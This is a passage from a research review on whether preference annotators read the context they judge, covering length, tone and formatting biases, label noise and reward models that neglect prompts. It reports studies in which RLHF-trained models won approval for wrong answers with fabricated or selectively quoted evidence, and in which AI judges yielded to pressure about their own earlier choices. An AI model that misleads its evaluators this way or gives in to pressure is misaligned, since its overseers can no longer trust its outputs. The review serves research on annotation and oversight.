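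| Long texts, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the models' outputs more often after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

Three minutes is enough to read about 710 words, less than a fifth of an average text, and the evaluators also had to read the argument. The time limit probably explains much of the high error rate before RLHF. It can't explain why the error rate rose afterward, because the limit stayed the same and evaluators used the full three minutes both times. The students checking programs even spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The model's output did change. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations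 full of statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

Evaluators could catch an invented quotation by looking it up in the text, but this would not help when the model had quoted a real passage selectively, which Wen and colleagues also observed. An evaluator who checks such a quotation finds it in the text and may become more confident in the wrong answer. After the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators more often accepted its wrong answers about long texts with 100% confidence. According to the stopping rule, annotators who could move on whenever they liked would read even less as their confidence rose.

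Wen and colleagues had no untimed condition, so they can't say how many of these errors more reading would have prevented. QuALITY's untimed readers scored 91.2%, which suggests that it would have prevented many of them, but those readers weren't shown a persuasive argument.

### A reward model that never saw the text

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later raised doubts about how Wen and colleagues trained their models. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the long-text task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the text itself. These models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only the beginning of each text, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases.

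Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but provided the full texts. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at around 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the texts again, accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full texts. Both the reward model and the model being trained received the full texts, so the result doesn't show how much each model's access contributed.

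In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, the original team says it deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. If so, the experiment tests the extreme case in which the score s(y) depends only on the response. Training on such a score rewards a model much more for sounding convincing than for becoming more accurate.

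The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, since a developer would normally give the reward model the full context. It affects the results for human evaluators less, because they had the text and still accepted most of the wrong answers after RLHF. But with better training, the model might have produced fewer wrong answers and less misleading arguments for them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation.

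### Telling the failures apart

QuALITY gives the clearest evidence of a failure to read, because people did much better on the same questions when they had time to finish the text. But the people who did worse lacked that time, so the study doesn't show how often people skip text they could read. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also couldn't read everything, but their additional errors are better described as failures to use the text, since the arguments distracted them from evidence they could have looked up. Kim and colleagues' translators failed to use or record the context, unless they never compared the segments at all. Siro and colleagues' workers used the context when it was short and on the screen.

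None of these experiments varied the content of a long attachment given to preference annotators. A researcher could do so with two versions of the lease, one that forbids dogs and one that permits them. Some annotators would have three minutes and others unlimited time, and all would answer a question about the dog clause after choosing a response.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Labels follow the clause only when time is unlimited | Annotators lacked the time to find or understand it |
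| Labels never follow the clause, and annotators can't say what it says | They didn't read it or didn't understand it |
| Labels never follow the clause, but annotators can say what it says | They didn't use it |

To test whether annotators notice errors but fail to record them, the researcher could add items in which both responses misreport the clause and check whether annotators mention the error in a comment box.

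Such an experiment can be modest in size. In PreferRead, two annotators gave different labels to the same item about 38% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 48% when the clause changes, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 380 pairs of labels with the same clause and 380 with different clauses. At 11 minutes per label, this would take around 280 hours of annotation for each time limit.

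## Experiments on response length, style and confidence

Researchers can also keep the context and reading time the same and make a response longer, more confident or better formatted. If annotators then choose it more often, the change has affected their choice, but it is harder to find out why.

Annotators may prefer a longer response for three main reasons. The extra words may make it better. Annotators may also read both responses in full and like fuller answers, or follow instructions that favor them. In the third case, the only one where length replaces reading, they read too little to judge the content and take length as a sign of quality.

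### Lawyers comparing legal work

The most detailed experiment on length comes from law. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as summarizing a credit agreement or finding weaknesses in a motion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every answer under a prompt that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance, so the researchers knew which answer was meant to be better.

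For each task, a lawyer saw three answers, one at each level, and either compared them in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a list of points that legal experts had written for that task. This produced 1,530 pairwise choices and 1,539 rubric scores.

Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, which would take about two hours to read at 300 words a page. Lawyers could skim or search them because, according to the instructions, most evaluations didn't require a complete reading. Lawyers were also asked to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. They couldn't declare a tie, even if the choice felt arbitrary.

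Lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.74 minutes for a rubric score. Comparisons also matched the intended order more often. Lawyers chose the answer meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores put two answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half. When the researchers pooled all judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match. Pooling strengthens any tendency the lawyers share, including a preference for longer answers.

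The answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and the excellent answer was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers' choices did, so the lawyers can't have relied on length alone. But these comparisons don't show how much length influenced them.

### Making the weaker answer longer

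Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the weaker answer was the longer one. They had the model write a new version of the weaker answer that was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the original had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000.

Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the excellent answer unchanged and the weaker one replaced by its longer version.

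| Comparison | Judgments | Chose the excellent answer before | Chose it after | Drop, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 points (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 points (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 points (11.3 to 41.1) |

To estimate the role of length, the researchers divided the excellent answer's original advantage into two parts. L is the part associated with being longer, and Q is everything else. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L:

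p(before) = 0.5 + Q + L

p(after) = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2 = 0.133. Adding them gives Q = (0.703 + 0.437) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.070. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 points of the original 20.3-point advantage, about two-thirds, which leaves 7.0 points. The 95% intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 points for Q. They do not account for any similarity between judgments on the same task, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

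This model predicts that lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if the answers had been equally long. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, so much of the apparent advantage of comparisons may come from length. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only 12 lawyers supplied the first and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

The calculation assumes that the new version differed from the old one only in length. But a model that has to write three times as many words will probably add some analysis along with the filler. If the additions made the weaker answer better by an amount worth δ in the win rate, the second equation becomes

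p(after) = 0.5 + Q − L − δ

With δ = 10 points, L falls to 8.3 and Q rises to 12.0. If the rewrite instead made the answer 10 points worse, perhaps by burying the important parts, L would be 18.3 and Q only 2.0. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a bias toward length from real differences in substance.

The model also assumes that a lead of 1,000 words helps the weaker answer as much as it helped the excellent one. But in the example, the longer answer was twice as long before the change and only one and a half times as long afterward. This may not matter much, because the size of the gap made little difference in the original comparisons. Lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words and 65.7% when it was at least 962. They may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

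### Whether the lawyers skimmed

At 238 words per minute, a lawyer could read about 457 words in the median 1.92 minutes. This understates how much of each answer they could read, because each answer appeared in two of the three comparisons and they didn't have to read it twice. The fair test is therefore whether they had time to read all three answers once.

The reported length ratios and gaps give a rough estimate of how much annotators had to read. If an intermediate answer has w words, the typical ratios imply about 1.41w for the good answer and 1.99w for the excellent one. The middle of the three gaps between these answers is then 0.58w. The median gap across all comparisons was 595 words, which suggests w is a little over 1,000. The three answers would total about 4,500 words and take 19 minutes to read.

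Three comparisons at the median time take less than six minutes, so lawyers would have to read almost 800 words per minute. But the median may be misleading, since a lawyer might read two answers slowly for the first comparison and then make the other two choices quickly. A more generous figure is the average time for all judgments, including the slower rubric scores, which was about 4.8 minutes. At that pace, three comparisons would take 14.5 minutes, and lawyers would still have had to read over 300 words per minute, with no time left for the documents.

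So most lawyers probably skimmed at least part of the answers. Skimming would have been easier because every answer had headings and most ended with a summary table or a list of key points. An experienced lawyer might compare two answers quite well from those.

Skimming doesn't show that the lawyers used length as a shortcut, though, and one result is evidence against it. The researchers split the completed tasks at the median time. Lawyers chose the intended answer in 64.9% of comparisons in the faster half and 70.8% in the slower half. Since the intended answer was almost always the longer one, they chose the longer answer less often in the faster tasks. If haste had made them rely on length, they should have chosen it more often. However, some of the fast choices may have been close to random, and the faster tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

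Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the intended answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more. The senior lawyers may have liked concise work, or cared less about the qualities the prompt had varied. Only seven senior lawyers took part, so the difference may also reflect a few individuals.

### Padding that adds nothing

A cleaner test of length adds words without adding content. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, using ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference. They lengthened the reviews by hand from an average of 268 words to 755, mostly by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the reviewer's multiple-choice ratings. They randomly assigned 458 researchers to rate either the original or the padded version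 of one review.

The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals. If one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, with ties split evenly. The gain was largest for coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padding covered almost nothing new.

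Taste doesn't explain the coverage scores well, because evaluators were asked whether the review dealt with everything it should, not whether they liked it. They may have inferred coverage from the amount of text. Some may also have read every word and given the reviewer credit for the copied abstract. Goldberg and colleagues did not record how much of each review the evaluators read, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

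People seem less impressed by padding when they can see versions of a response with and without it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to create pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model exaggerated the feature in a response, then rewrote the result to remove it. People therefore compared two rewritten texts, which reduces the risk that they were reacting to some other effect of rewriting.

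For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, their choices had a slightly negative correlation with the exaggerated features (r = −0.12). This is evidence against a general human preference for long, fancy or flattering responses, although the average combines five quite different features.

The two experiments are compatible, because evaluators can more easily notice that padding adds nothing to a review when they also see the shorter version. Preference annotators see both responses, which should protect them against obvious padding. Comparison would protect them less in a case like the lawyers', where two long answers differ throughout and the longer one may contain something useful.

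*Judging the Judges* (2026) pairs some responses with longer versions that add only filler, and pairs complete responses with versions cut short. A judge who cares only about length always prefers the longer version, while one who cares about quality prefers the complete response to the shortened one but doesn't favor added filler. The experiment tested AI judges, but the same pairs would work with human annotators.

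### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowd workers who had not seen these instructions then marked errors in the responses. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

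| Tone | Factual errors found by crowd workers / researchers | Misstatements of the prompt found by crowd workers / researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% |
| Unchanged | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% |
| Confident | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% |

The crowd workers got the order backward, finding the fewest errors in the confident responses, where the researchers found the most. The cautious responses had fewer factual errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels may not be entirely neutral, but the gaps are large.

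Errors that misstate the prompt matter most for understanding how annotators judge responses against a given context. Some prompts contained a news article to summarize or a list of product details, so workers could find these errors without outside knowledge by comparing the response with text on the same page. Yet a confident tone widened the gap here as well, from 6 percentage points for cautious responses to almost 17.

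These workers paid at least some attention to the prompt. When one of two responses had been written for a different prompt, they rated it lower over 97% of the time. But they could often have seen at a glance that a response was about the wrong subject, while to catch a wrong number they had to go back to the article. They may have checked less when a response was worded confidently. They may also have read everything and believed the response, in which case its confident tone reduced their checking more than their reading.

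*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) tested how a model's stated confidence affects people answering questions. Participants gave their own answer, saw a model's answer and could then revise theirs. Some also saw how confident the model was. They had almost the same final accuracy as participants who saw only the model's answer (69.9% versus 69.0%), but were more confident in their own answers (84.5% versus 77.7%).

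Participants who saw the model's confidence also gave their *initial* answers faster over the ten rounds. The researchers suggest that repeated exposure to the model's answers and confidence may have caused this. This fits the stopping rule, since people who expect a reliable answer have less reason to work on their own. However, participants saw confidence as stated percentages rather than as a confident tone, and none of them had to choose between two responses.

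### Long answers with obvious mistakes

In another experiment from 2023, reported in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 or 50 words, with or without deliberate errors. Some of the errors were absurd, such as a recommendation to deal with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The researchers collected judgments from 377 crowd workers and 20 people with master's degrees, whom they call experts. They summarized the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of d points means an expected score of

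1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a tie counts as half a win. The table converts their ratings into expected scores for the answer named first.

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words, against correct, 50 words | 67% | 68% |
| Correct, 100 words, against major errors, 100 words | 59% | 83% |
| Correct, 50 words, against major errors, 100 words | 42% | 69% |

Both groups had about the same preference for the longer of two correct answers. The experts took around two minutes per comparison and caught most of the major errors, so they probably weren't judging by length instead of reading. Longer answers can be more useful, and the scoring criteria included level of detail.

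The crowd workers treated errors differently from the experts. According to the ratings, they slightly preferred a long answer with major errors to a short, correct one. Random clicking alone can't explain this, because it would also have weakened their preference for length. But the expert figures come from only 200 comparisons, so small differences between the groups mean little.

When Wu and Aji had people judge accuracy separately, crowd workers rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short, correct ones. The correct answers had an expected score of 51% among crowd workers and 81% among experts. Taste doesn't explain the crowd workers' ratings, because someone who noticed an error but liked the answer anyway should have marked it down for accuracy.

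These results are the strongest sign in this group of experiments that people chose without taking in the text. The interface made workers wait 20 seconds before submitting, but that is only enough time to read about 80 words, and two long answers had about 200. The workers may also have read the answers without considering whether they were true.

### Formatting

Formatting is easier to see than accuracy, so annotators could use it as a shortcut too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed votes from Compar:IA, a French site where people compare chatbots, and found that bold text had the strongest link with winning of any formatting feature. A response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 54%. This estimate controls for which models wrote the responses and for four other formatting features. But the analysis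 wasn't an experiment, so the bold text may not have caused the wins. For example, a model may use more bold text on questions that it answers well.

Bharadwaj and colleagues constructed pairs that come closer to isolating the effect of lists. Reward models chose the version with a list about 90% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so the majority must also have preferred the list in most cases. The majority did not show such a preference for most of the other features in the study.

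This preference can be sensible, since a list helps readers find the step they need and bold text can guide a skimmer to the main point. Some annotators also have instructions to reward formatting. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, state that better-formatted responses are preferred when the user hasn't requested a particular format. An annotator who reads every word and then follows this rule produces the same label as one who looks only at the layout.

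### Telling taste from a shortcut

The three explanations of a length effect make different predictions.

| Explanation | Does useful extra content help a response? | Does empty padding help? | What happens to the benefit of padding when people read more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | No | There is none to change |
| Taste | Yes | Yes | It remains |
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | It shrinks |

Padding responses can separate quality from the other two explanations, but to separate taste from a shortcut, a researcher also needs to know what people read. None of these experiments both changed a surface feature and recorded reading in enough detail. Yang and colleagues changed length but recorded only total time. De Langis and colleagues recorded which words people read, but used existing pairs of responses in which length, content and style all varied together.

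Recording how much annotators read in a padding experiment would be a good start, but annotators who already like long responses may read more of them. A researcher should therefore also assign annotators at random to two groups. One group could choose a response whenever they liked, while the other would have to go through both responses paragraph by paragraph first. Mouse recordings could show whether the second group read more.

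Suppose annotators who could choose at any time preferred the padded response 65% of the time, while those who had to go through the full text first preferred it 52% of the time. Most of the preference for padding would then have come from using length as a shortcut, and getting annotators to read more would largely remove it. If the second figure were 64% instead, the annotators would like longer responses even after going through them, and more reading would not change their labels.

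## What finished labels and reward models reveal

Few preference datasets record how annotators read, so a developer usually has only the prompts, the responses, the labels and perhaps a reward model trained on them. Differences between labels from annotators who ignored the context and labels from those who read it carefully should be detectable in this material. But forgetfulness, vague questions and shortcuts in the reward model's training can produce similar patterns.

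### Swapping the chosen response

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone replaces the response they chose. Fifty people on Prolific each judged 20 pairs of responses from the Anthropic dataset that Bai and colleagues collected. No response was longer than about 80 words. After ten of the 20 choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected.

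Participants objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the rejected answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

Wu used language models to sort the justifications by the response they described, then checked the results by hand.

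| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| General praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of the trials (second row), participants described a response that was no longer on the screen, which is evidence that they had read something. Some may have noticed the swap, taken it for a technical fault and written what the page required. Nine participants who had not objected to any of their four swaps described the swap in a questionnaire afterward.

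Participants made their choices before the swap, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. The experiment tests whether they remember a response when the page shows no other response for comparison, not whether they read the prompt. A participant who read everything carefully could forget which of two similar responses they had picked, and one who skipped the prompt could catch the swap by remembering a few words of their chosen response.

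The study casts doubt on written justifications as proof of careful reading. Participants justified choices they had not made, and these justifications were similar to genuine ones in length and timing. A developer who asks annotators to explain each label, as Wang and colleagues did, can't assume that a fluent explanation describes how the annotator chose the label.

Wu also falsely told fifteen AI judges that they had chosen the other response. Nine accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, acceptance rose significantly for four of the fifteen, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but urged the judge to reconsider, the median judge gave in 91.4% of the time.

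### How wrong labels change a reward model

To test whether a reward model trained on careless labels performs noticeably worse, Wu randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the 160,800 resulting comparisons and tested them on 8,552 others with the original labels.

With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It fell by 4.5 points with 30% reversed and reached chance only at 50%. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving when Wu had reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

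Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If annotators choose response A with probability p, and someone reverses a share s of the labels at random, the new probability is

p′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

As long as the share of reversed labels, s, is below 50%, the response that won more often before the reversals still does, so a model with enough data ranks the pair correctly, but the winning response's lead shrinks. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 75% of the time leads by 1.10 points. Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers its win rate to 62.5% and its lead to 0.51 points.

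Many individual verdicts can also change even when accuracy changes little. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model already disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs. Many of these changes presumably canceled out, with some verdicts becoming right and others wrong.

Errors from skimming would be harder to detect than these random ones. Wu tested on the original labels, but a developer's test labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels, so they would contain the same errors.

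It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal nearly disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is surprising, because a reversed close call should mislead a model less than a reversed clear preference. Wu suggests that close calls contribute most to what the model learns. If so, skimming would be especially harmful on close calls, where an early guess is least reliable.

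Scores also became more closely tied to length as the labels became noisier. The Pearson correlation between length and score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% reversed. At 50%, it was 0.15, but the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, was 0.39. Wu's summary compares the 0.16 with the 0.39, which are different measures, so the comparison can't show how much the correlation rose.

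The labels at 50% contain no information about which response anyone preferred, so the model trained on them can't have learned from the annotators to rank responses by length. That tendency must have come from the model or the training process. A length bias in a reward model therefore doesn't show that the annotators had one.

Wu then used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half the labels reversed picked responses that the model trained on the original labels scored no higher than random picks. Yet the first model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Such a rise is bound to happen, since the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of eight, but a developer watching only those scores would think the responses were improving.

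### Annotators who contradict themselves

A developer can also check the labels for annotators who give conflicting answers. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate how harmful a single prompt is from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between responses. They found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

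The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore shifts verdicts toward "harmful", but the new verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and someone who clicks 100 every time without reading would be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

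One study compared annotators' ratings of three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. This person may have skimmed the second version, or read it in full without understanding the technical language.

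PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, contains some exact repeats. In 44 cases, an annotator had given the same response to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases by likely cause:

- They put 25 down to the lack of any real preference. One person had rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- They attributed 14 to preferences that people form on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same annotator, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other.
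- Four looked like failures to do the task properly. In one, the chatbot had merely repeated the prompt, and the annotator rated this 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, which suggests that they hadn't read it the second time.
- One seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

Few of these cases clearly point to poor reading. But the sorting relies on the researchers' judgment, and careless clicking could also explain the ratings for "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. It also varied with wording and topic, which suggests that inattention was not the only cause.

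Instructions can cause inconsistency too. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) that preference labels often conflict because the instructions are incomplete or annotators want different things. An annotator asked to choose the "more helpful" response without knowing what the user needs may favor a brief answer one day and a detailed one the next, even after reading both in full each time.

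### Predicting labels without the prompt

A more direct way to test whether labels depend on the prompt is to train one model on the prompts, responses and labels, and another on only the responses and labels, then compare how well they predict new labels. If the first does clearly better, at least some annotators must have used the prompt. If the two do equally well, the result is harder to interpret.

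Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and predicted the label from the difference between the two responses' embeddings. Embedding the prompt together with each response did not improve their predictions.

The responses alone contained much of the available information. The researchers measured AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Their figures imply that the response embeddings averaged about 0.70, compared with 0.77 for a reward model they trained as a benchmark. The embeddings achieved about three-quarters of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

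There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, where the prompt often determines which response is right. Their method may also have made the prompt hard to use. If they subtracted one embedding from the other as before, anything the prompt contributed equally to both would have canceled out.

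*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that human labels favored longer responses only modestly, too little to conclude that annotators simply chose the longer one. Neither length nor similarity to the prompt was enough to separate chosen responses from rejected ones.

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model trained with the full context, deleting more and more words from the beginning of each conversation. They used the same Anthropic dataset as Wu.

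| Context removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| First 50% | 71.9% |
| First 90% | 68.5% |
| First 97% | 61.8% |

The researchers conclude that the model relies mostly on the response. But the last few words of the context also matter, because removing the part between 90% and 97% of the way through lowered accuracy more than removing everything before it. In a context of 84 words, the average in PreferRead, the last 10% is about eight words, which may be enough to show what the user's final question is about.

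### Splitting a score into two parts

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, measure a reward model's dependence on the prompt by dividing its scores into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The prompt-free part r₂ depends only on the response y, while the prompt-related part r₁ also depends on the prompt x. Since only the gap between two responses affects the predicted choice, the researchers divide the gap Δr in the same way. They choose the prompt-free gap Δr₂ so that

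average over x of σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂) = ½

Once they subtract Δr₂, the remaining score favors neither response on average. The average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce these two responses.

In the lease question from earlier, one version of the lease permits dogs and the other forbids them, and both are equally likely. Suppose a reward model scores the well-organized "yes" 3 points above the clumsy "no" when the lease permits dogs, and 1 point above it when the lease forbids them. The prompt-free gap is then 2, because σ(3 − 2) and σ(1 − 2) average to one half. The prompt-related gap is +1 for the first lease and −1 for the second. Its sign is correct both times, but for the second lease it is too small to outweigh the prompt-free gap in favor of the "yes".

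To test how much a real reward model's scores depend on the prompt, Mao and colleagues took one that scored well on common tests and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two responses' scores stayed centered on their original values. This may not mean the model ignores prompts, because the new prompts were random and both responses were usually off topic. A careful person choosing between two off-topic responses might also pick the one they had preferred before, because it was better written.

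A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers used preferences from Reddit, and for half of the data they added a copy of each comparison with the label reversed and a sentence added to the prompt to make the reversed label correct. If people had preferred the longer response, for example, the new prompt asked for the shortest possible response. A model could therefore learn the right labels only by using the prompt. With ordinary training, the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt still accounted for most of the score gaps between responses.

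A reward model can give the prompt little weight even when the labels depend on it. Mao and colleagues explain that each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt, so a model can fit the training labels by learning which responses won without learning why.

### Reward models with shortcuts of their own

Other research suggests that reward models can also neglect context for reasons unrelated to how annotators read. Dou and colleagues found that the information needed to judge a response tends to be near the end of the context, and they suspect that reward models learn to neglect the rest as a result. They also edited some conversations by hand so that a good response no longer fit, and the reward model still gave it a fairly high score. These were a few selected cases, and they concern the score of one response, whereas a predicted preference depends on the difference between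 two responses' scores.

The design of reward models may also contribute. Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, attribute part of the problem to the usual architecture, which processes text in only one direction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, found that reward models learn to ignore the context from comparisons in which quality depends only weakly on it. This will happen even if annotators label every such comparison carefully and correctly.

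Reward models for mathematics show a similar pattern, although they learn from labels of whether a solution is correct rather than from preferences. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, used one to pick the best of 16 solutions, which raised average accuracy on four tests from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they removed the question from the reward model's input, accuracy was 66.1%, so most of the improvement remained.

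Yet the model did use the question when it was there. Scores changed more when Xu and colleagues paired a solution with the wrong question than when they deleted the question, and they changed most when the correct question had its numbers altered. Deleting the question probably made little difference because a worked solution usually repeats the numbers and shows what the problem was. Movva and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their result. A response that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" reveals much of what the user asked for.

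Changes to the training method can also recover information that ordinary training misses. Mao and colleagues trained first on comparisons with small prompt-free gaps, and their model's accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72% to 82% with the same training labels. Dou and colleagues changed the training objective so that the reward model gave more weight to relevant parts of the context. A summarization model trained with this reward model won 62% and lost 29% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model. Part of this gain may come from the language model that picked out the relevant parts, but both results suggest that the labels depended on the context more than the standard reward models did.

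### Items where the context decides

On ordinary data, predicting labels from the responses alone is a weak test of whether annotators read the prompt, because the prompt adds little when one response would be better in almost any context. Suppose 90% of items are like this, and annotators choose the better response on them 85% of the time. On the other 10%, the better response depends on the context, and each response is equally likely to be the better one. Careful annotators are still right 85% of the time on these items, while annotators who ignore the context choose the more polished response 70% of the time. The table shows the best accuracy any model could reach in predicting each group's labels.

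| Model's input | Careful annotators | Annotators who ignore the context |
|---|---|---|
| Responses only | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Context and responses | 85% | 83.5% |

Even if every annotator used the context, giving it to a model would improve the model's predictions by only 3.5 percentage points. Dou and colleagues' reward model also lost 3.5 points when they removed the first 90% of the context, so this loss is compatible with careful annotation.

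The test separates careful annotators from careless ones much better if a developer collects labels only for items where the better response depends on the context, and shows each pair of responses with two contexts that call for opposite choices, like the two versions of the lease. In the example, a response-only model could then predict careful annotators' labels no better than chance, but could predict the labels of those who ignore the context 70% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, with four responses to each question and a separate prompt written to suit each response. Three Skywork models average between 65% and 70% on it.

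## Tests of interfaces that direct attention to the context

If annotators judge answers to the lease question without opening the lease, a developer can redesign the annotation page to make the lease harder to skip. Researchers have tried questions that annotators must answer first, quoted evidence, highlights, smaller units of judgment and help from AI. Most of their experiments measured something other than preference labels, such as whether a web page is relevant to a search.

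| Evidence | Designs |
|---|---|
| Tested on preference labels | Responses split into single claims; context written out as a checklist |
| Tested on related tasks | Questions about the text before a rating; quoted evidence; highlighted passages; clause-by-clause judging of summaries; quotations, verdicts and summaries from AI |
| Used or proposed without a controlled test of label accuracy | Interpreting a summary before seeing its source; splitting a book into parts; comprehension questions about the ends of responses |

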